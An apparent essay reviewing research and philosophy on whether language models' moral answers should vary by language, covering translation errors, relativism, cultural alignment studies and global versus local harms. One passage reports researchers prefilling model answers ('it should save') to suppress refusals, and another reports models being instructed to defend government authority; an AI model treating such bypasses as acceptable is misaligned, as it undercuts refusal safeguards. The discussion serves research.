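Words such as "cruel" and "brave" both describe an act and judge it, while "good" and "wrong" describe little. Philosophers call concepts that do both *thick*. One example is the Chinese concept *xiào*, usually translated as "filial piety", which covers respect and care for parents and, traditionally, mourning them and continuing the family line.

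Bernard Williams and John McDowell argued that nobody can fully separate the description in such a concept from the judgement. An outsider who did not see why *xiào* matters could memorise a list of examples and still not know how Chinese speakers would apply the word to a new case. If this is right, no English question means exactly the same as a question about *xiào*. English speakers who lack the concept don't sort acts in that way, so they are not denying that an act shows *xiào*.

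Hare and, later, Simon Blackburn replied that the description can be separated from the evaluation, even if the description is long and untidy. A translator can describe the conduct in neutral terms, such as giving up a job because a parent asked, and then ask whether it is good. People who share a concept can also disagree about what is good. Xunzi and his opponents shared the concept of *xiào* but argued over whether a good son must always obey.

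Two speakers can disagree about whether an act shows *xiào*, usually translated as "filial piety", only if both use the concept, but they can disagree about the conduct itself even if only one does. A survey could compare their views of the conduct by asking about living with parents, supporting them and obeying them, but not by asking a single question about "filial piety".

Li and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of English and Chinese verdicts. They scored each dilemma on standard moral themes, and authority gave inconsistent results across their two collections. The English-language dilemmas, taken from Reddit, were mostly about families, while the Chinese ones were mostly about institutions. When they split authority into *xiào* (filial piety) and *zhōng* (loyalty to institutions), they could predict the models' verdicts better. The English category had combined two duties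 that Confucian ethics names separately.

### Whether a model has the same concept in each language

If a model represents fairness differently in Tamil and English, its answers in the two languages may be about different things. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognise seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. For each concept, they gave a model pairs of texts, such as a request for help making breakfast and one for help making a bomb, and calculated the same kind of arrow that Oppong and colleagues later used for African languages. The model counted as recognising the concept in a new pair if the arrow ranked the two texts in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. Averaged over the concepts, even the smallest models succeeded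 on more than 65% of pairs in every language in their training data.

The arrows were less alike. In a small Llama 2 model trained mostly on English, the other languages' arrows resembled one another more than they resembled the English ones. In BLOOMZ, whose training data was spread more evenly across languages, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up at most 0.5% of the data. Like the gaps in refusal, these differences follow training data more than culture, which fits the transfer-failure reading.

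However, Google Translate produced all the non-English texts, and the labels came from the English originals. If Tamil speakers judge some cases of fairness differently from those labels, a model that had learned their judgments would have scored worse. Xu and colleagues deliberately left such differences for later work. Their models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

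### What back-translation can and cannot show

Researchers often check a translation by *back-translation*. Someone who has not seen the original translates the new version back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches missing words, lost negatives and other plain mistakes. It would probably have caught the item in the Stanford safety tests in which "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car".

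Back-translation does not catch an error that both translators share. "Filial piety" becomes *xiào* and comes back as "filial piety", although the two do not match exactly. "Listen to your parent" may also come back unchanged from Korean. Back-translation favours stiff, literal wording, which is easy to reverse, over natural wording that conveys the intended question. Because it compares only words, it also cannot show what facts people will assume.

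Another check is to repeat a study with a different translator. Li and colleagues first translated their dilemmas with language models, then repeated the experiment with Google Translate. The language of the model's reasoning still had about twice the effect of the language of the dilemma, so the result does not depend on one particular translator. This check also misses errors that the translators share.

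Even when the translation is sound, a changed verdict is hard to interpret. The models in that study tended to judge people less harshly in Chinese than in English, but they ranked the moral considerations almost identically in both languages (an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Li and colleagues mostly interpret this as the same priorities with a more lenient threshold, although they also write of "genuinely different moral frameworks" in their conclusion. The threshold may have nothing to do with values, since a model might give a guilty verdict less often in Chinese if it sounds harsher in that language. The models' reasoning was also only about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English, and shorter reasoning was associated with milder verdicts.

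### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The largest test of translated moral questions uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. It collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 19 models with those from the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants.

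The team wrote 460 scenarios in English, had Google Translate put them into 107 languages, and presented the two options in both orders. To discourage refusals, they began each answer for the model with words to the effect of "it should save". They then calculated how often the model chose humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The misalignment score is the distance between these six shares for people (h) and for the model (m):

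misalignment = √[ Σ (h_k − m_k)² ]

The sum runs over the six choices, so the score ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Most models matched people poorly. Only three Llama models scored below 0.6, which means a typical difference of about 25 percentage points on each choice, and GPT-4o mini scored 1.45. The measure penalises a model for giving the majority answer too consistently. If 80% of people would save the younger person and the model always does, that counts as a 20-point error.

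Jin and colleagues then found that models do not match people better in widely spoken languages. Misalignment did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers in any of the 19 models, with correlations ranging from −0.07 to 0.09. For the best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

This counts somewhat against the transfer-failure reading, which predicts the worst match in the languages where a model had the least training. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of training, since a language such as Bengali can have many speakers and little training text. Jin and colleagues write that models do not favour high-resource languages, but to show this they would need to compare misalignment with the amount of training text in each language.

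The result does not support the normative-variation reading either. Llama's answers differed between languages, but not along obvious cultural lines. When the team grouped languages by the model's answers, Dutch was grouped with Amharic and Tamil, German with Bengali and Swahili, and English with Chinese and Arabic. The model also valued pets more highly in the group that includes Georgian and Filipino than in the others. Following Davidson, we should suspect a bad translation or the model's weak grasp of the language before concluding that it had absorbed a local fondness for animals.

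The translation checks cannot settle whether a difference between languages is moral disagreement or mistranslation. Jin and colleagues collected 169 sets of ratings covering 44 languages. Filipino did well, with 4.68 out of 5, but nobody rated Georgian. Many scores come from a single rater, including 5.0 for Southern Sotho and 2.26 for Polish. Even English scored 4.53, although translating English into English should lose nothing. Rewording alone also changed many answers. When the team rephrased the opening sentence in five ways within the same language, models gave the same answer to at least four versions in only about 76% of cases. Every translation rewords the question, so some differences between languages would appear even if the models' values were the same in every language.

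All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated the test on this scale with current ones.

### Questions written in each language

Researchers can avoid mistranslation by collecting questions and judgements separately in each language, but then they can't compare the answers exactly. A model that does worse in Hindi than in English may be worse at judging Hindi speakers' dilemmas, or the Hindi dilemmas may be harder. A test can include a few carefully translated questions in both sets to link them, although a mistranslation in those would distort the comparison.

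*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of question in six languages to test 13 open models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, both from 2026. It is the nearest thing to a newer version of the trolley study, though with different dilemmas. On questions collected separately in each language, it scored the models' agreement with the majority of local annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

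Farid and colleagues conclude that translation cannot be the main reason for the English advantage. That is fair for this set, since nobody translated it. The result fits a failure to transfer across languages, but the Hindi-speaking annotators may also have been more divided than the English-speaking ones, which would make their majority answer harder to predict.

A set of dilemmas judged by Chinese annotators gave a different result. After the dilemmas were translated into the other five languages, the models agreed with the annotators most in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. If Chinese text had given the models Chinese values, agreement should have been clearly highest in Chinese.

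The researchers also examined the reasons one Qwen model gave. It argued mainly from consequences in five languages, but mainly from duty in Hindi. They note that this is broadly consistent with earlier work on South Asian ethics. But Hindi was also the language in which the models agreed least with local people, so the emphasis on duty may not reflect what Hindi speakers think about these dilemmas.

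Finally, the team tested whether the values that local annotators reported in a questionnaire predicted the models' choices. None did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Concern for others, which many psychologists consider close to universal, did not predict the choices in any of the six languages. The native set is much smaller than the translated ones, so the test could have missed a modest link, but so far the models' answers do not seem to follow the values of each language's speakers.

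## Whether a model should follow the values of the community it serves

Models mostly fail to answer as the speakers of each language would. Developers could train them to come closer, using survey answers or the judgements of local people, but whether they should is a moral question. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that human values are too diverse to fit one universal model. Premise by premise, the case for following local values is:

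1. Communities differ in their moral beliefs.
2. A developer has no authority to rank those beliefs.
3. So a model that serves a community should act on that community's values.
4. So differences between a model's answers in different languages should stay if they match those values.

People often defend this argument with *moral relativism*. The term covers a factual claim about what people believe, a philosophical claim about moral truth, and sometimes a rule about how to treat people who disagree. Someone can consistently accept the factual claim and reject the other two, so each needs its own defence.

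### Disagreement does not make moral truth relative

*Descriptive relativism* is the factual claim that moral beliefs differ fundamentally between communities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a strict definition that also requires the disagreements to be much more significant than the agreements, which is hard to establish. People in some societies defend arranged marriage, polygamy and harsh punishments for blasphemy, which appal people in others. But versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts, and bans on lying, stealing and killing are very common. Some apparent disagreements also arise because people apply the same value in different conditions. In *Descriptive relativism*, the philosopher David Wong (1998) gives the relativist's reply that different conditions cannot explain disputes over eating animals or the moral status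 of a foetus.

The argument for following local values does not need the strict claim. Its first premise is true if communities disagree about some of the questions people ask chatbots, and surveys leave little doubt that they do.

*Metaethical relativism* is the claim that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a community's standards. "Polygamy is wrong" could then be true in one society and false in another. Disagreement between societies doesn't prove relativism, because one side may have its facts wrong, reason badly or be protecting its own interests. Even if a dispute could never be resolved, that might be because nobody can know the answer, or because moral judgements are neither true nor false.

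Gilbert Harman further argued that saying someone ought to do something implies that they have a reason that could move them to do it. He thought people usually have such reasons because they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave. Since groups have made different agreements, an act can be right relative to one and wrong relative to another. Many philosophers reject Harman's first claim because they think a cruel person ought to stop being cruel even if nothing would move them to. Also, if a few powerful people dictated the terms of an agreement, the others may have been prudent to accept, but it is hard to see why that makes the terms morally binding on them.

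Under Wong's own relativism, a morality has to make cooperation possible and let people flourish, so it must include some form of reciprocity, for example. Wong thinks more than one morality can meet these conditions and be true, and these moralities might rank individual rights and social utility differently. But a community's acceptance of a norm is not enough to make it correct. A developer who followed Wong would have to judge whether a local norm met Wong's conditions, and according to the case for local values, developers lack the authority to make that kind of judgement.

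Bernard Williams defended a narrower view, the "relativism of distance". We could never adopt the outlook of a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call that outlook just or unjust. If another outlook is a real option for us, we may judge it. Critics ask why our inability to live like a samurai should stop us from calling the samurai's code unjust. The view also does little to exempt the norms of present-day communities from outside judgement. Koreans and Americans move to each other's countries and marry each other, so many of each group's norms are real options for the other.

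### Relative truth does not imply tolerance

In this debate, tolerance means not interfering with people who act on moral judgements we reject, when reason cannot settle the disagreement. Relativism does not imply that everyone ought to be tolerant, because if every moral truth is relative to a community, so is the truth that people ought to be tolerant. If a society's standards required it to spread its values abroad, tolerance would be wrong in that society, and a developer from there would have a duty to export its morality.

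Relativists also have to say whose standards apply. Some choose the standards of the person being judged, but more often they choose those of the person making the judgement. On the second view, a developer in California who decides what advice to give users in Seoul may apply Californian standards.

Wong tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose free speech is a right by our standards, while another society restricts its press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, facts and logic alone may give that society no reason to accept our justification, so we should not interfere with its press laws. But the principle, which Wong took from Kant, already requires tolerance. Relativism only extends it to more cases, and only for people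 who accept the principle.

Wong later argued that any adequate morality must value having peaceful, non-coercive relations with people who disagree and trying to learn from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument rests on the part of Wong's theory that applies to everyone, not the relativist part. Psychologists have found that people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant, but that doesn't show that relativism is a good reason to be tolerant.

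Even if there is a duty of tolerance, the third premise does not follow from it. People can let their neighbours raise children as they see fit without recommending the neighbours' methods. Similarly, a developer who must not rank moral beliefs could have the model describe several views or decline to take a side. An argument that the model should act on the community's values needs a reason to think the community has a claim to decide.

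### A version that needs no relativism

Political philosophy offers such a reason. John Rawls observed that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different views about how to live, which Rawls called reasonable pluralism. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applied the idea to AI. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument are unlikely to bring them to agree.
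2. People are free and equal, so no group may simply impose its moral doctrine on the others.
3. A developer who built one doctrine into a powerful technology would be imposing it, even if the doctrine were true.
4. So the principles for such a technology should come from a procedure that the people affected can accept as fair.

Someone who believes in a single true morality can accept all of this, because it is about who may impose which values on whom. Gabriel calls the alignment problem "political not metaphysical".

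Rawls's work gives some support to aligning models with local values. He allowed that societies which are not liberal may live by principles they have endorsed themselves. One way to respect this self-determination would be to align a system with the principles of justice endorsed where it is used. Gabriel thinks this approach has limits. Some societies endorse oppressive practices, and only a "naive" cultural relativist would let whoever governs a territory decide how to use AI there. Local alignment would also do nothing to prevent conflict between decent communities with different moralities. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide by country.

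Gabriel therefore looks for global principles and discusses three ways to find them. One is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different beliefs support the same principles for their own reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. However, the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, give a model little guidance on most requests. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

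Another approach is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. They would probably want safe systems and might give priority to the worst off. A user might ask a model whether to obey a parent who objects to a new job. People behind the veil would not know whether they were the parent or the child, or whether they agreed with their community, so they might well prefer a model that explained the local expectation and left the choice to the user.

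The remaining way is to combine people's views by voting, but a vote can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies for how a model should give advice about parents.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decide for yourself | Weigh both wishes | Obey |
| B | Weigh both wishes | Obey | Decide for yourself |
| C | Obey | Decide for yourself | Weigh both wishes |

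Suppose two groups out of three prefer "decide for yourself" to "weigh both wishes", two prefer "weigh both wishes" to "obey", and two prefer "obey" to "decide for yourself". Whichever policy the developer picks, a majority of the groups would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. Gabriel still thinks discussion and voting can give principles a legitimacy that argument alone cannot, because people have then actually endorsed them.

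In a later paper, *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treat alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel largely leaves open who controls the procedure and who implements its results. This gap is serious as long as a few companies train the leading models. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov examine collecting moral judgements from crowds, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. They argue that none of these existing methods gives a model's answers enough justification or legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

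A community also needs some way to decide which values to endorse. South Korea has a parliament, but Spanish speakers as a group have no body that could endorse anything. Fairness is a reason to respect what people have chosen, not whatever a model picked up from web pages. If Korean text made a model more deferential to parents, Koreans would not have endorsed that result, even if it matched a survey. They haven't endorsed the answer the model gives in English either, so this argument doesn't justify a developer replacing one answer with the other before asking the people concerned.

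### Dissenters, majorities and old surveys

The case for local values relies on the false assumption that a community has one set of values. When Gardels asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort China's models, Lee answered that different cultural zones censor different things. But a government's rules are not the same as its people's values. Although China's internet regulator requires AI output to "embody core socialist values", a Chinese citizen who wants to criticise the Party is as much a part of the community as the regulator.

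Researchers who use surveys avoid confusing the state with the people, but they still have to decide how to account for minorities. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) acknowledges, as an earlier team did, that there is no obvious way to treat disagreement within a country. The study compared ten models with people in ten countries and found that the models tended to exaggerate how much people agreed, even when they identified the majority view correctly.

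One reply is that a model should match the whole range of opinion in a community and not just the majority. This works better for a survey than for advice. Suppose that 60% of users think a grown child should obey a parent about a job and 40% do not. A model that recommends obedience 60% of the time, at random, matches the community perfectly. The chance that a given user gets the answer they favour is

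0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If a community is split 60/40 between two views and a model gives each view in that proportion, a user has a 52% chance of getting the answer they agree with. The chance would be 60% if the model always gave the majority view. Matching the range of opinion therefore serves individuals worse, on average, than ignoring the minority does. It makes more sense for the model to describe both views in one answer, as *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends when it calls for systems that represent several conceptions of the good. However, a user who wanted a recommendation then doesn't get one.

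It is also a mistake to treat majority opinion as an authority. In a fair election, people know what they are deciding, hear arguments, and can reverse the result later, and many countries protect some rights from majority vote. But people who answer a survey are not voting on what a chatbot should tell others. Gabriel gives two more reasons to distrust stated preferences. Many of them concern how other people should live, such as whom they may love. Others reflect narrow opportunities. For example, a woman whose family never let her work may tell an interviewer that she doesn't want to. Defenders of local values can reply that a developer who overrides such answers claims to know better than the people who gave them. That is a fair warning, but it applies equally to a majority that overrides its dissenters.

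Values also change. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors, so tying AI too closely to present morality would be a mistake. A developer could update the model after every survey, but if people take advice from a model trained on the last survey, their answers to the next one may partly reflect the model. Johnson (2026) describes this worry in *Measuring the Machine*: "What we measure, we amplify." The size of this effect is unknown. A universal rulebook can also become outdated, and it would then be outdated for every community.

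### Is cultural alignment the wrong goal?

Some critics object to treating a culture as something a developer can specify. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that researchers reduce culture to fixed categories such as nationality or religion, then count a model as aligned if it resembles a benchmark that nobody has justified. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message, and an observer needs to know the situation to tell them apart. They conclude that a model can be culturally aligned in a particular exchange with a user, but not in general.

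Bravansky, Trhlík and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, draw a similar lesson from tests of GPT-4o, whose cultural alignment depended on how people set up their interaction with it. They propose asking users which of their values matter for a given system instead of building in survey results. *Culture in the Code* (2026) goes further by questioning whether machine-learning researchers should have the authority to define human values, and warns that their systems may destroy the practices that give those values meaning.

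These are good reasons to distrust a single score for how Korean a model's values are, but they are less help to a developer deciding what a model should do when a user gives no context. The developer trains one model for millions of exchanges, so it needs a general policy. If it didn't specify any values, the training data would determine them.

### What people value and what they think others value

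The phrase "a community's values" can mean what its members value or what they believe their community expects. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected both for the Re3Culture dataset, which they present in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires and answered concrete questions about subjects such as family and work, giving their own views and, separately, the views they thought their community held.

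The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. When the team had language models play members of these communities, the models' answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to personal values in nearly every culture. They also tended to resemble the answers of people aged 18 to 44 more than those of older people. The team suggests that models more readily reproduce widely visible ideas about a culture than the range of what its members think.

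The difference between people's private views and perceived expectations matters for advice. Most people in a town might privately think grown children should choose their own jobs but believe that their neighbours disagree. A model that followed perceived expectations would tell everyone to obey their parents, which would help preserve a norm that few of them hold. But if a user asks how relatives are likely to react, the model needs to base its answer on perceived expectations.

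Re3Culture also shows how much people within a community differ. On a standard values questionnaire, the average distance between groups in the same culture, such as age groups, was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The participants do not exactly represent their countries' populations, and the four Asian communities studied may differ less from one another than a wider selection would. Even so, these figures make it hard to defend using a national average as the target for everyone in a country.

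A person's general values also did little to predict their priorities in specific cases. When the team used questionnaire answers to predict which of two values the same person would put first in a concrete situation, the predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be stronger, because a language model had to translate each person's reasons into the questionnaire's categories, which probably added errors. But priorities also changed with the subject: averaged over the four communities, people put conformity above self-direction on law and social justice, but well below it on personal life choices. A developer who knew only that a community valued conformity could easily build a model that gives its members the wrong advice about a job.

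### A single standard is also a value judgement

The opposite argument is that everyone deserves the same protection from harm, whatever language they write in. If a model gives weaker protection in Hindi than in English, it treats Hindi speakers worse, so it should apply one standard in both languages. The argument is strong, especially for people whom local values serve badly. A dissident, or a gay teenager in a hostile town, gains nothing from a model that repeats the majority's opinion.

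But when a model answers differently in different languages, the difference does not show which answer is right, so someone has to choose the standard. "The same protection" could mean an equal chance to decide for oneself or equal security within a family, and these can lead to different advice about parents. In practice, as *Culture in the Code* argues, the values called "human" are often Western.

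The transfer-failure reading therefore assumes that the right answer is the same in every language. This is a moral premise, which is not an objection to it, since the case for local values rests on moral premises too. But it means a developer cannot present uniformity as the neutral, technical option. The premise is about as secure as a moral claim can be when a user wants help with murder, but when a user wants advice about a parent's wishes, the developer has to argue for it and not just call the gap a bug.

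### Human rights in eight languages

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, provide a case relevant to both readings. They used GPT-4.1 to write scenarios in which a government restricts a right from one of 24 articles of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each article had a mild and a severe restriction, each set in normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster, for a total of 144 scenarios. In one mild scenario, the government requires people to do three months of paid community service after they finish their education. In a severe one, security forces detain people without charge or access to a lawyer.

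Google Translate put the scenarios into seven other languages. Eleven models then wrote a paragraph on whether each action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Most models approved of the restrictions noticeably more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

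The paper is inconsistent about Romanian. Its abstract groups Romanian with English as a language of low approval, but its results group it with Russian, Arabic and Zulu, where approval was slightly higher. A companion test, with scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights, has figures for four languages. The table gives the scores of five models and the average for all eleven.

| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
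|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of eleven | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

On this test Romanian is a little above English and well below Chinese, so either grouping is defensible. The Chinese result is more consistent, since all eleven models approved most in Chinese, whether their developers were American, French or Chinese. The average gap between Chinese and English is 0.54 points, or about 0.45 without GPT-3.5. It is no wider in the three models from Chinese developers, where it averages 0.36.

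Neither reading explains the pattern easily. If too little training text caused the high scores, Chinese should not be among the worst languages, and Zulu should be worse than Hindi. Local political values don't easily explain why Chinese and Hindi have similar scores, since China and India have very different political systems. When the researchers told the models to defend government authority, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more in English than in Romanian or Chinese, which suggests that its training to resist such instructions transferred only partly to those languages. But this is a single model, and most of the others were easier to sway in English.

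Translation may account for some of the gap. One English scenario describes a hurricane that left much of a country "without power", meaning electricity. The Chinese version uses a word that means political power or authority. Surveillance of the storm's survivors may well seem more acceptable in a country where authority has collapsed. The researchers checked their translations by translating them back into English, and Chinese scored nearly as well as Spanish, which scored best. That check would probably miss this error, because the Chinese word also translates back into English as "power".

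Samway and colleagues' results cannot show whether the models' answers resemble local opinion, because they collected no ratings from Chinese or Hindi speakers in those languages. Their human comparison is also too small to be useful, with four computer science students rating 20 of the scenarios in English only. The students chose the same score in 21% of comparisons, and their averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, a much wider spread than the average gap between English and Chinese.

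Several findings would point to error. The gap might shrink when native speakers correct the translations. Or the models might approve more of almost anything in Hindi, including policies that extend people's rights, which would suggest a general tendency to agree. To show a local value, researchers would have to put the corrected scenarios to large samples of people in each language. For scenario i, let

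- m(i) = the model's score in Hindi − its score in English
- h(i) = the average score of Hindi speakers − the average score of English speakers

If the model has learned local values, m should be large in the scenarios where h is large. If it scores everything half a point higher in Hindi, its average could match that of Hindi speakers by chance, but m would not rise and fall with h.

Suppose a model did follow local values, and 70% of Hindi speakers approved of detention without charge in an emergency. The model's answer would then reflect a common local view, but that wouldn't make it right. Rights such as freedom from arbitrary detention exist largely to protect people whom a majority is willing to sacrifice, and the people in detention have the most at stake. A defender of local values could reply that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is only one standard among many. The American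 Anthropological Association took roughly this position in 1947, when it told the United Nations that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. Yet people in many traditions, perhaps including some detained Hindi speakers, have since found their own reasons to support human rights.

A local majority should count for more in the case of community service. The Declaration allows the law to limit rights for the sake of public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Reasonable people disagree about whether three months of compulsory service is such a limit, and a country that adopted it after open debate and a fair vote would have a good claim to decide for itself. The vote would settle what the law is, but a user who asks a model whether the law is acceptable may still want to hear the case against it.

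## Which behaviour may vary by language and which may not

A government could win majority support for both detention without charge and compulsory community service, yet the majority seems to count for less in the first case. Such cases suggest a mixed position, in which a model keeps a fixed core of behaviour in every language and adapts the rest to local norms. The argument for it is short:

1. Some answers do serious harm that local approval does not excuse.
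2. On many other requests, several answers are acceptable, and communities prefer different ones.
3. So a model should avoid the seriously harmful answers in every language, and may follow local norms in choosing among the acceptable ones.

The core rules out some answers to a request, and local norms can guide the model's choice among the rest. If a user asks for help hurting someone, the core leaves only refusal, so local norms can affect only its wording. If a user asks whether to obey a parent who objects to a new job, the core might rule out advice to put up with violence at home. It would still allow "obey", "weigh both wishes" and "decide for yourself", and a model could lean towards one of these in Korean and another in English.

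The mixed position uses each of the two readings where it is most convincing, but people can still disagree about what the core covers. A developer who puts individual freedom in the core will rule out "obey", while one who puts duty to parents there will rule out "decide for yourself". Even someone who takes human rights as the core has to decide whether three months of compulsory service violates them.

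### Global and local harm

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) introduced a distinction between global and local harms that seems to offer a line between core and periphery. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language and label every prompt as a global or local harm. Global harms are those that people worldwide recognise as harmful, such as help with suicide. Fully understanding a local harm requires some knowledge of a culture or its history. An example is a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out, should not receive an education.

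The writers labelled 34% of the prompts as local, but the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Societies may differ that much, or the groups of writers may have understood the label differently.

The label "local" means that a reader needs local knowledge to recognise a harm, not that communities disagree about it. A Norwegian who learned who the Badjao are would probably object to the prompt as much as a Filipino would. The rule against denying an ethnic group an education is the same in both countries, and only the facts needed to apply it are local. Many local harms therefore belong in the core of behaviour that may not vary by language.

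Aakanksha and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of harm helps with the other. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. The examples covered global harms only, local harms only, or both. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training on preferences between pairs of answers. The figures for the original model are calculated from the reductions the team reports.

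| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Each kind of training reduced both kinds of harm. Surprisingly, local examples helped more with global harms than global examples did. I would expect a mix of the two to fall in between, but it did no better than global examples alone, so the advantage of local examples may be partly chance. This advantage was also smaller when the model learned to imitate good answers, with 11.0% of answers to global prompts harmful after local-only training and 12.7% after global-only training.

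In the model trained on both kinds of harm, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts increased. Aakanksha and colleagues do not know why French was an exception.

All these figures rely on GPT-4 as the judge. In a sample of answers from the model trained on both, GPT-4 rated 14.4% as harmful, while native speakers rated 30.5% harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues consider the agreement high because the two gave the same verdict on about 80% of answers. But GPT-4 rated only about half as many answers harmful as native speakers did, so it could easily have overlooked local harms, which would make the transfer look better than it was.

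### Four responses to a local norm

A model can "follow" a local norm in four senses. It *knows* the norm if it can state it correctly when the norm is the topic. It *mentions* the norm if it brings it up without being asked. It *complies* if it keeps its own answers within the norm, and it *endorses* the norm if it presents it as right.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *XL-SafetyBench* that chrysanthemums are a bad thank-you gift in France because people there associate them with death. The table compares this taboo with a lèse-majesté law, which makes it a crime to insult a monarch. Thailand's law allows up to 15 years in prison for each offence.

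| Response | Chrysanthemums in France | Lèse-majesté law in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Explains what the flowers signify | States what the law bans and the penalty |
| Mention | Warns a user who plans to give them as thanks | Warns a traveller who plans to post a joke about the king |
| Comply | Suggests other flowers | Refuses to repeat or discuss criticism of the king |
| Endorse | Tells the user that giving them is wrong | Tells the user that critics deserve prison |

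In the flower example, a model can safely comply with the taboo. The user wants to please someone, and roses will do that better. The model doesn't have to judge whether the taboo makes sense, only recognise that breaking it may upset the recipient. Endorsing the taboo would be a little silly but would hardly hurt anyone.

Warning a user about a law has very different consequences from enforcing it. Suppose a traveller in Bangkok asks a model to polish a joke about the king before posting it. A warning about the legal penalty helps the traveller whether the law is just or not, and supports the law no more than a guidebook that lists local penalties. If the model refuses because the king's dignity must be protected, it has started to enforce the law. It is still debatable whether the model should polish the joke after the warning, since it would be helping someone take a serious risk. But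 that concern is about the traveller's safety, and it would apply equally to a plan to swim in dangerous water.

Suppose a Thai student asks what critics of the monarchy say. A model that complied with a broad reading of the law would withhold the arguments the student needs to judge it. If the model also failed to mention the law, the student could not tell that anything was missing. Silent compliance is worse in this respect than an open refusal, because a student who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

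A company may have to comply with a law it does not endorse, for instance because a court could fine it or jail its local staff. That reason depends on where the company operates and where the user is, not on the language of the request. A Thai exile in Paris writes in the same language as the student, but nobody there can prosecute the exile or the company for insulting the Thai king.

Blasphemy laws are more complicated because some users sincerely hold the religious norm behind them. A Muslim parent may ask for a children's story that does not depict the Prophet. A model that agrees is following the parent's wish, which is different from refusing to depict the Prophet for anyone in the country because the state forbids it.

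Mentioning a norm can also be unnecessary or harmful. Most French users know about chrysanthemums, and constant reminders of the lèse-majesté law could frighten a journalist away from lawful reporting. Whether to warn a user depends on how likely they are to know the norm and how much they could lose by breaking it.

### Whether models mention the norms they know

Choi and colleagues measured something close to the first two responses. They tested ten leading international models and 27 built for particular countries. The tests covered ten country-language pairs, including France with French, India with Hindi and the United Arab Emirates with Arabic. For each country, two native speakers helped select twenty norms in areas such as gifts, food, mourning, forms of address and the law.

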